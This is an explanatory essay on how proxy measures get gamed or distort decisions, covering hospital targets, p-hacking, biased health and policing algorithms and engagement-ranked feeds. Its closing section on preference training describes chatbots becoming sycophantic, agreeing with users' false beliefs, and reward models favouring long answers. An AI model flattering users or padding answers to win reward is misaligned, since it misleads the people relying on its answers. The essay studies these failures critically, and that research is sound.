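Ambulance services in the UK had to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that all the UK countries shared this target, but only England used it to rank services, through star ratings. The target had existed since 1996, yet in 1999–2000 some English services reached only about 40% of these calls in time. At the end of the first year in which the target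 counted towards the star ratings, the worst service reached close to 70%.

Some of that improvement existed only in the records. An official inspectorate found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The number of responses in the corrected records jumped at eight minutes and dropped immediately afterwards, much like the exam scores in New York, whereas accurate records show an uneven decline as response times increase. Services also defined life-threatening calls differently, and the proportion of emergency calls they put in that category ranged from less than 10% to more than 50%.

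Hospitals found other ways to meet their targets. Some brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Patients were also supposed to reach a bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, and hospitals could meet that rule by moving trolleys into a hallway and calling them beds.

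The worst documented harm occurred at a large hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the reported progress was genuine, because nobody had audited the figures systematically. In 2004–05, the official figure for patients who left emergency departments within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had done so. Some may have misjudged the time. Still, the survey figure had also improved, from 69% in the equivalent survey for 2002–03.

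### How a gamed target saved lives

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied how the four-hour target affected patients' health. The target applied to every public hospital in England, and there were no systematic data on waits from before it came into force, so they could not compare hospitals with and without it or waits before and after. Instead they used bunching, the cluster of patients who left the emergency department just before the four-hour mark. They fitted a smooth curve to the rest of the data to estimate how long these patients would have stayed without the target.

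The NHS four-hour waiting time target shortened the stay of affected patients by an average of 21 minutes. Stays that it brought from over four hours to under four hours were 59 minutes shorter on average. Deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among affected patients, and this relative reduction shrank to about 3% by the end of a year. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, the chance of dying within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%, which meant about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

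Gruber and colleagues also found considerable distortion. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients to wards instead of sending them home. The additional patients received little treatment there, which suggests that many were admitted to stop the four-hour clock. Government payments to hospitals for inpatients rose by about 5%. Even so, the cost of each year of healthy life gained was broadly in line with that of other treatments the health service pays for.

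Under the four-hour target, a doctor whose patient has waited three and a half hours can treat the patient faster, admit the patient to a ward as a formality, or have someone change the record. Faster treatment can save a life, while a needless admission mostly wastes money and a false record does nothing for the patient. All three improve the official figure, so a spike in recorded waits at four hours doesn't show which one the doctor chose. Deaths are a better guide, because the target did not reward hospitals for reducing them and hospitals could hardly fake them.

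The target could do good despite the gaming because long waits are themselves dangerous. Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients to find out whether shorter waits or extra admissions explained the fall in deaths. The target shortened waits by different amounts for patients with more and less severe conditions, and deaths fell by different amounts too. When wards were less crowded, the target led to more extra admissions but no larger fall in deaths. A VoxEU summary of the research cautions that these comparisons are not causal. Other research also links longer waits to more deaths. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) cites Canadian research from 2011 and a later analysis of the complete official data from English emergency departments.

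The mortality estimate depends on the assumption that the patients doctors hurried through were similar to the others. Gruber and colleagues found little meaningful difference in the characteristics they could observe, but doctors may have noticed differences that the data omit. The estimate also covers only emergency patients, not those whose eye appointments were cancelled, for example, so it cannot show whether the targets as a whole did more good than harm.

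### Significance and publication in science

In many scientific fields, the conventional pass mark for a result is a p-value below 0.05, and scientists call results that meet it "statistically significant". A p-value is the probability of obtaining results at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. Significant results are usually easier to publish, and publications help scientists get jobs and grants.

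Researchers can get a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold without intending to cheat. Suppose a psychologist who believes that sleep improves memory gets a p-value of 0.08. The psychologist checks the data, notices that two participants may have misunderstood the task, and removes them. The p-value falls to 0.04, and the psychologist stops checking. Removing those participants may be reasonable, but the psychologist would probably never have looked for them if the first result had been 0.04.

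This is confirmation bias, and the reward for positive results encourages the same behaviour. If journals rewarded findings of no effect equally, a researcher would have less reason to stop checking at a p-value of 0.04. But the analysis that supports the psychologist's belief also helps the psychologist's career, so neither motive counteracts the other.

A little freedom in the analysis greatly raises the rate of false positives. If a treatment does nothing and a researcher tests five unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one is statistically significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, instead of the intended 5%. In 2011 Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated a researcher who combined four common kinds of flexibility, such as adding participants after a first look at the results, and found a false-positive rate of 61%.

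Published p-values bunch much as the exam scores did. In 2012 E. J. Masicampo and Daniel Lalande collected 3,627 p-values between 0.01 and 0.10 from three psychology journals and found more just below 0.05 than a smooth curve predicted. In 2016 Abel Brodeur and colleagues examined about 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals and found a shortage of p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and a hump just below 0.05. They estimated that 10–20% of the results that only just reached significance did not belong in that group.

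Part of the pattern comes from selection, because journals reject insignificant results and researchers don't submit them. Selection would explain the shortage of p-values above 0.05, but not easily the hump just below. Brodeur's team allowed for selection by assuming that more significant results are more likely to be published, and the 10–20% remained after that adjustment. In a later study of 25 economics journals, Brodeur, Nikolai Cook and Anthony Heyes found less of this distortion in randomised trials than in studies that used instrumental variables, a statistical method that leaves the researcher more choices. Neither study could distinguish self-deception from deliberate manipulation, since the two behaviours produce the same p-values.

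Institutions also count a scientist's publications and citations. The best-known summary is the h-index, the largest number h such that the scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4.

In 2012 Daniel Acuna, Stefano Allesina and Konrad Kording reported that a formula based on the h-index and a few other facts could predict 92% of the variation in neuroscientists' h-indices one year ahead and 48% ten years ahead. But a scientist's h-index can never fall, so part of its future value is already known when the prediction is made. Orion Penner and colleagues showed in 2013 that this makes such predictions look more accurate than they are.

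The h-index's ability to predict itself is also weak evidence that it measures the quality of the science. In 2021, Vladlen Koltun and David Hafner compared the h-index with a separate measure, scientific awards, and found that the correlation between them had fallen substantially. They linked the decline to changes in authorship, since a paper with hundreds of authors can raise the h-index of all of them. This fits Goodhart's law, but large collaborations also have good scientific reasons to exist, and awards are an imperfect proxy for quality too.

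The evidence on publication counts is disputed. Linda Butler reported in 2003 that Australian universities published more after part of their funding began to depend on how many papers they published, and that the increase was greatest in lower-impact journals. Peter van den Besselaar and colleagues re-examined the case in 2017 and concluded that the impact of Australian research had improved. Both readings remain possible because the evidence comes from one country, with no comparison group.

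### What researchers admit

Surveys can cover behaviour that published papers don't show. In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported a survey of psychologists at US universities. They invited nearly 6,000 and received 2,155 responses, a rate of 36%. They told some participants that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, which they judged using a scoring rule. The table gives the share who admitted to ever doing each thing.

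| Practice | Without the truth incentive | With the truth incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Left out some of a study's outcome measures | 63% | 67% |
| Checked for significance before deciding whether to collect more data | 56% | 58% |
| Reported only the studies that "worked" | 46% | 50% |
| Presented an unexpected finding as predicted | 27% | 35% |
| Falsified data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The incentive raised admissions of fraud proportionally the most, which suggests that ordinary surveys understate serious misconduct more than they do common shortcuts. In 2009 Daniele Fanelli combined earlier surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or altering data at least once, while 14% said they knew of a colleague who had falsified data. The 14% figure is not a direct estimate of how many scientists cheat, because several people may have the same colleague in mind.

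In 2022, Gowri Gopalakrishna and colleagues published a large survey of researchers in the Netherlands. For the questions about fraud it used randomised response, a technique in which chance determines some of the answers, which makes it possible to estimate the overall rate without revealing what any individual did. About 4% of respondents had fabricated data in the previous three years, and about 4% had falsified data. Half reported frequently engaging in at least one questionable practice, and those who felt more pressure to publish were more likely to do so. Only 21% of the researchers invited took part.

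The surveys had response rates of 36% and 21%, so the people who did not answer could change the results considerably. The estimates may be too low because guilty researchers avoided the surveys, or too high because people who worry about misconduct were keener to answer. Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz also argued in 2016 that asking whether someone has ever done something exaggerates how common it is, and that some of the practices are acceptable in certain circumstances. For example, a researcher might leave out an outcome measure because the equipment broke, not because the result was inconvenient.

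Self-reports are least reliable when the bias is unconscious. A psychologist who removed two participants, unaware that wanting a better result had influenced the decision, could honestly deny ever having excluded data for that reason.

### Forms of gaming and the traces they leave

Another kind of gaming, holding back, is harder to see in these records. Managers who expect next year's target to be based on this year's result have a reason not to do too well. Bevan and Hood describe Soviet factory directors who took care to exceed the plan by only a little, and cite research that found the same effect in cost targets for English health care in the 1990s.

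Some surgeons may also choose easier cases, avoiding high-risk patients when their death rates are public, even though those patients often have the most to gain from an operation. With a typical death rate of 2%, one more death in 100 operations raises a surgeon's rate by half. Bevan and Hood describe the evidence that surgeons avoid high-risk patients as anecdotal.

| Form of gaming | Example | Trace in the data |
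|---|---|---|
| Threshold effects | New York teachers raised failing exam scores to the pass mark | Too few results just below the threshold and too many at or just above it |
| Holding back to avoid a higher target | Soviet directors exceeded the plan only slightly | Results that cluster a little above the target and rarely go far beyond it |
| Neglect of the unmeasured | A hospital cancelled follow-up appointments for eye patients | Worse outcomes in work that does not count |
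| Choosing easy cases | Surgeons avoided high-risk patients | A drop in the average risk of the patients they accept |
| Relabelling | Hospitals called trolleys in hallways beds | A sudden change in how many cases fall into a category, with little change in treatment |
| Fabrication | Chicago school staff altered pupils' answers | Improbable answer patterns, and gains that vanish on a retest |

Most of these traces can also have innocent explanations. A surgeon's patients may become lower-risk because another hospital has opened a specialist unit, and a factory may exceed its plan by 5% because it has a good planner. The timing of a change can help to separate the explanations. For example, if directors are holding back output, it should rise once they know it will no longer affect the next target, while a factory already working at capacity should show no such increase.

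## Audits of algorithms trained on proxy labels

A prediction algorithm can distort decisions even when nobody is gaming a measure. Developers train it on past cases with recorded outcomes, called labels. If the label is a proxy for the outcome that matters, the algorithm can predict the label accurately and still consistently overestimate or underestimate that outcome for a whole group of people, an error researchers call label bias.

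Suppose an insurer wants to find its sickest patients and trains an algorithm to predict spending. Patients in group A see a doctor whenever they need one, and each chronic illness costs $2,000 a year to treat. Patients in group B live further from a clinic and miss appointments, so each illness costs only $1,500. An algorithm that predicts spending perfectly gives the same score, $6,000, to a patient in group A with three illnesses and a patient in group B with four. More spending data would not help it identify the sicker patient.

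### Health spending as a measure of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) found racial bias in commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software predicted each patient's medical spending from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

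The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. Among patients with the same score, later healthcare costs were about the same for both groups. At the median score, spending averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, so anyone who checked the software against its own label, cost, would have found little wrong. But at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

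Black patients generated $1,801 less medical spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport problems, competing demands from work and children, mistrust of the health system and doctors' biases, but their data cannot show how much each matters.

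### What a different label changes

The study's best-known result is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation, not from an algorithm trained on a new label. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until patients of both races were equally sick at the cutoff. It used patients' actual health over the following year, which a hospital would not know when selecting them.

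To test the effect of changing the label, the researchers trained three algorithms on the same kind of data, again without race, each with a different label.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
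| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the training label from total spending to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The retrained algorithm was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones.

Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

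The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than its white patients. A label that combined predicted health with predicted spending cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. These results come from past data, so they do not show whether patients' health improved once hospitals used a better label.

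The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for health. A condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who see doctors less often may look healthier than they are. The true gap could therefore be larger than the study found. Also, the sickest patients are not always the ones extra care would help most.

### Later audits and rules

The choice of inputs matters as well as the choice of label. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which accidental injury, sinusitis and colon cancer screening were significant predictors. None is relevant to strokes, but all identify people who use a lot of health care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines the choice of risk factors in the health spending case. When the label is spending, adding an input such as the number of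 past specialist visits can make the predictions more accurate while lowering the scores of sick people who rarely see a specialist. Following the usual advice to add any information that improves prediction can therefore make label bias worse.

Developers may be able to spot a bad label before they build a full system. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a tool called AEquity on the choice of total spending, avoidable spending or chronic conditions as the label. With only 1,024 patients, half of them Black, the tool could identify the label that led to the least bias. However, it can only compare labels that are already recorded.

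US regulators have since added and removed protections. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) bars healthcare providers from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patients. The rule covers paper flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. Providers had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology noted that changing priorities and a reorganisation of the department had made enforcement uncertain. A court later struck down other parts of the rule, and HHS (2026) confirmed that the rest remains in force.

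LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that in July 2026 HHS removed liability for "disparate impact", meaning discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent, from a separate set of civil rights regulations. Software that ignores race but predicts a biased label is a clear example. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in October the office that certifies health record software dropped a requirement to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, including what data it learned from and how well it performs. The change takes effect around the end of the year, and hospitals will then have to find other ways to learn what a tool actually predicts.

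### Arrest records and patrols

Label bias can grow when an algorithm's predictions affect the data it learns from next. Predictive policing software, for example, uses crime records to estimate where crime will occur. Police then patrol those areas and add the arrests they make there to the records.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past policing has left 60 recorded arrests in district A and 40 in district B. The police have 100 patrols a week, and every two patrols lead to one arrest in either district. If the police divide the patrols in proportion to the records, they send 60 to A and 40 to B, and make 30 arrests in A and 20 in B. The totals become 90 and 60. A still has 60% of recorded arrests, so the bias has not grown, but the new arrests seem to confirm that A has more crime.

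If the police instead send every patrol to the district with the most recorded crime, they make 50 arrests in A and none in B. The table shows how A's share of the records changes under each rule. The last column also includes 25 crimes a week reported by residents in each district.

| Week | Patrols in proportion to records | All patrols to the top district | All patrols to the top district, plus residents' reports |
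|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 73% | 68% |
| 3 | 60% | 84% | 71% |
| 10 | 60% | 93% | 74% |

A's share approaches 100% without reports from the public and levels off at 75% with them, still far from the true 50%. Using a more general model, Ensign and Friedler (2017) also find in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that these reports weaken the loop but do not remove it. Dividing patrols in proportion to records is not safe either, because if A has even slightly more crime than B, each patrol there adds slightly more arrests, and A's share of the patrols slowly climbs towards 100%.

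Ensign and Friedler show that police could prevent this by changing the data they feed into the software, without altering the software. In the example, police could count arrests per patrol instead of total arrests. Both districts would then show one arrest for every two patrols, provided the police still sent some patrols to B.

Ensign and Friedler's results come from mathematics and simulation. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial system, on real drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It picked out mainly Black neighbourhoods, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) cites this work in describing how extra patrols lead to extra arrests, which then become new training data. Lum and Isaac also simulated this loop,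 and no police officer acted on their predictions.

There is less evidence from actual use, and it is less alarming. In 2018 Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler reported on a randomised trial in Los Angeles, where police followed the algorithm's predictions on some days and human analysts' predictions on others. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol. The analysts worked from similar records to the algorithm, so they may have shared its biases. The trial covered burglary and vehicle crime, which victims usually report, so the feedback loop should be weaker than for drug offences.

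### Measuring bias amplification

A model can also amplify a bias in a single round of training. In 2017 Jieyu Zhao and colleagues studied a model that labelled photographs with an activity and the person doing it. Women appeared in 67% of the cooking photographs in the training data, but the model identified the cook as a woman in 84% of cases.

This can happen because predicting the more common answer improves accuracy. If a model cannot detect whether the cook is a man or a woman, predicting "woman" every time gives the highest accuracy, 67%. A model that correctly identifies the cook's gender in half the photographs and predicts "woman" in the other half would therefore predict "woman" in about 84% of all the photographs (half of 67% plus half of 100%). The match with the real figure is partly luck, but the example shows how training a model to minimise errors can increase a skew.

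*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) tested when models amplify bias by creating artificial groups, such as upright and inverted images. Amplification occurred mainly when the model could recognise the group more easily than the class it was supposed to predict. This fits the guessing explanation, because group membership is most useful when the model has few other clues.

Researchers disagree about how to measure amplification. Zhao's team looked at the share of each activity's images that showed women, and checked whether a majority became larger in the predictions. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) points out that this ignores how many women and men the dataset contains overall, which could be, for example, 800 images of women and 200 of men.

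| | Women cooking | Men cooking | Women's share of cooking images | Gap between the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 120 (15%) | 80 (40%) | 60% | 25 points |
| Model's predictions | 100 (12.5%) | 100 (50%) | 50% | 37.5 points |

Men were already more likely than women to be cooking, and the model has widened that gap. The 2017 measure nevertheless shows a decrease in bias, because women's share of the cooking images has fallen from 60% to 50%. Wang and Russakovsky's measure would correctly show amplification, because it compares the rates within each group.

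Wang and Russakovsky's measure also separates two kinds of mistake that the older one combined. A model might label a woman standing in a kitchen as cooking because she is a woman, or it might label a man at a stove as a woman because he is cooking. Developers can avoid the second mistake by not predicting gender, and Wang and Russakovsky recommend caution about predicting it in any case.

Researchers still disagree about how to measure bias amplification, despite the newer measures. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) argue in *DPA* that some measures based on counting fail when the training data contain equal numbers from each group, and that others cannot detect a reduction in bias. They propose measuring how well the task label predicts a person's group and how well the group predicts the label. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) reports that an earlier measure for image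 captions could give inconsistent results depending on which software converted the sentences into numbers.

These measures of bias amplification all use the training data as their baseline. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that eliminating amplification only returns a model's bias to the level in the data. The health software would have looked almost faultless by this standard, because it predicted spending about equally well for both races. A strict cutoff can also magnify a bias after the model has made its predictions, as in the earlier example of two groups of schools.

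### From people to models and back

A biased model can in turn change the people who use it. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" slightly too often. They then trained an image model on these answers and had a new group of 50 people do the task with the model's help.

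| Who judged the faces | Judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| Model trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New group, before seeing the model's answers | 49.9% |
| New group, while working with the model | 56.3% |
| New group, in the last block of trials | 61.4% |

The new participants answered each set before seeing the model's answer, and the table counts only those initial answers. They had therefore learned to see the faces as sadder and were not just copying the model.

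To find out why the model exaggerated the bias, Glickman and Sharot trained it on other labels. When the labels were correct except for a 3-point lean towards "more sad", the model reproduced that lean. When the labels were random with the same lean, the model classified every set as "more sad". As with the cooking photographs, the more common answer was the best predictor available to the model. A model trained on inconsistent human judgements can therefore turn a slight bias into a large one, even if the inconsistency itself favours neither side.

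People who worked with other people's answers instead of a model's showed no significant increase in bias. This was partly because those answers were less biased, but beliefs about the source also mattered. Participants who were told that the model's answers came from another person still became more biased, but less so than those who knew the answers came from a model. Participants changed their minds in 32% of disagreements when they were told that human answers came from an AI, compared with 11% when they knew the answers came from people.

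In a separate task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 percentage points raised their estimates by about 2 points, while an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large relative to their usual variation.

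Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. When prompted for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. After people looked at these images, they picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32% before. This share did not rise among people who looked at abstract patterns instead.

The experiments cover each step of the feedback loop, but nobody trained a second model on the answers of people whom the first model had influenced, so the "snowball effect" that Glickman and Sharot describe is a prediction. Glickman and Sharot also do not know how long the change in people's judgement lasts. In the first group the original bias faded with practice, which suggests that the change might fade too once people stop using the model.

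### What people click and what they say they want

Social media platforms mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, comments and viewing time. Engagement is easy to record and brings in advertising revenue. In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, Hildebrandt (2022) argues that these ranking systems may change users' preferences to suit the platform instead of serving their existing ones.

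In a 2025 audit of Twitter, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared posts the engagement algorithm chose with the newest posts from accounts each user followed. The algorithm showed more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but it may also have shown them fewer opposing views.

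Engagement can also raise a post's rank, which brings it more engagement. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) tracked Reddit's r/popular feed and found that posts with many comments and recent activity stayed on it longer and moved up. Posts higher on the feed received comments faster, and a larger proportion of those comments were toxic or later removed by moderators. Toxic and removed comments also predicted a longer stay, though less strongly than overall activity. The study observed these patterns without changing the ranking, so some posts may have risen and attracted hostile comments because their topics were controversial.

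*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults curate their own news feeds and compared these with a feed that ranked the same posts for engagement. The comparison gave most weight to the top of each ranking, where users are most likely to look. The users' feeds had less in common with the engagement feed than randomly ordered feeds did. Engagement was therefore a worse proxy for these users' stated preferences than random ordering, because it tended to put posts at the top that they would have put lower down.

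However, stated preferences are also a proxy. People may ask for serious news because they want to be the sort of person who reads it. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reorders a feed using users' answers to a survey about their values, but acknowledges that those values may differ from what users want to see. Its method also reorders only posts that the platform's engagement algorithm has already selected, so it cannot restore posts that algorithm left out.

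The best test is whether people prefer the resulting feed, and so far they do not always prefer it. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), an interview helped users describe what they wanted. Users approved the descriptions but did not prefer the feeds built from them to a simpler baseline, partly because the interview collected many preferences without establishing which mattered most. A minor dislike could therefore exclude a post the user would have enjoyed. The researchers have since added a step in which users rank their preferences.

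*Compass* (2026) compares how long people watch each video with whether it matches their lists of things to see more of or avoid. With only 15 participants, the study is too small to support firm conclusions. Both of the systems it compared also filtered out videos on the "avoid" lists, so it could not measure how long people would have watched videos they said they did not want.

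## Experiments on language models trained for human approval

AI companies train chatbots partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These choices are a proxy for answer quality. A rater may choose an answer because it is correct, but also because it is long, sounds confident or agrees with the person who asked. Researchers can repeat the whole training process in a laboratory and control how strongly the model is optimised, which they can rarely do with schools or hospitals.

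### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers take a language model that has learned to write from a huge collection of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then begin preference training, which has three steps.

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.
2. A reward model learns to predict the choices by giving every answer a score.
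3. The language model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The scores usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

If two answers have equal scores, raters should choose each half the time. An answer that leads by half a point should win 62% of comparisons, and one that leads by two points should win 88%.

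Because the reward model's scores may be badly wrong for answers unlike those the raters saw, developers usually add the penalty described earlier for moving away from the starting model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives the quantity that training tries to maximise as

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model,

where β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the language model change more in pursuit of reward, so it means more optimisation pressure.

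### How a small lean grows

The best possible model under this objective has an exact form. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β).

Suppose answers that agree with the user get a bonus of d and all answers otherwise score the same. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(d/β). The table shows the effect of a half-point bonus (d = 0.5) on a chatbot that initially agrees with users' mistaken beliefs 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9).

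| Penalty strength β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 94% |

A half-point bonus means raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time when the two answers are otherwise equally good. With a weak penalty, training amplifies that modest preference until the chatbot almost always agrees.

The effect depends on the total difference in reward. If correct answers also receive 0.8 for accuracy, agreement with a mistake scores 0.3 points lower overall, and at β = 0.1 its share falls from 10% to about 0.6%. A bias towards agreement therefore does the most harm on questions where raters cannot tell which answer is right, and little harm where they notice errors and care about them more than agreement.

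### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than answer accurately. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

Sharma's team also tested a reward model that Anthropic had used for its chatbot Claude 2. It scored a flattering answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

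Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training turns such preferences into behaviour. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not, and let w = exp(reward / β) be the weight that training gives the answer. Then

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, w) / average of w,

where the covariance and the average are over answers from the starting model. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty strength, so their formulas look different.) Sycophancy rises exactly when agreeing answers tend to have higher weights. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the formula gives a rise of 84 percentage points, from 10% to 94%.

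When optimisation is weak, only average rewards matter, so sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average. Strong optimisation gives more weight to the best-scoring answers and can reverse the result. Suppose a model agrees with the user half the time and corrects them otherwise. Every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 3. At β = 1, the rate of agreement rises to 58%. At β = 0.5, where optimisation is stronger, it falls to 26% because the few high-scoring corrections get much more weight. A few very high-scoring flattering answers could instead make strong optimisation increase sycophancy. Testing a model after light training may therefore tell a developer little about what longer training will do.

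The size of the change also depends on the starting model, and Shapira and colleagues note that it almost disappears if that model is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user thinks. But strong optimisation weakens this protection. At β = 0.1, a half-point bonus raises the rate of agreement from 0.1% to about 13%.

Raters can favour agreement in most comparisons without creating a bias towards it in the reward model, because a few agreeing answers that almost always lose can pull down the average reward. Suppose 19 in 20 agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, but the remaining one is so bad that it wins only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement still wins 57% of comparisons overall, but its average reward is lower than that of correction.

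Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took questions from tests of trivia and common misconceptions and added either a mistaken guess by the user or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct the user. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), then scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

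The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts, though not reliably. The instructions may have changed the answers' tone as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length. A few prompts are odd tests of accuracy, including one in which the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue.

A second experiment used a reward model to pick the best of n answers. As n grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is partly expected because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But the answers came from a different language model in each experiment, so the pattern was not specific to one model's answers. A version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, was also more sycophantic after preference training than before.

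Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising above its starting rate. In the simple example, this penalty is 0.5, which cancels the bonus and returns agreement to 10%. Of all the models whose sycophancy doesn't rise above the starting rate, the one trained with this penalty is the closest to what ordinary training would produce, so it should keep most of the other benefits of training.

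They did not test the correction. It needs a detector that can recognise agreement, including agreement implied by what a chatbot mentions and leaves out, and a model trained against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. The correction also does not remove any sycophancy the starting model already had. In 2024, however, Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

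Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when people rate the answers to their own questions, because they may share the misconception. OpenAI used such ratings in a 2025 ChatGPT update that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. Separate raters should weaken the effect, but Shapira and colleagues have not tested this.

### Length and formatting

Raters also tend to like longer answers. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used human preferences to train models that summarised posts from Reddit. Raters preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, and about 65% after an adjustment for length. Length therefore accounted for about a quarter of the model's margin above 50%.

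Prasann Singhal and colleagues found a larger effect in 2023. They trained models on three kinds of question, compared the rewards of answers of similar length before and after training, and found that most of the increase in reward came from longer answers. They then replaced the reward model with a simple reward for length, which reproduced most of the improvement from preference training. However, an AI judge measured that improvement, and it may also have favoured long answers. Some questions need a long answer, so a developer who removed the whole effect of length on the reward could make the chatbot too brief.

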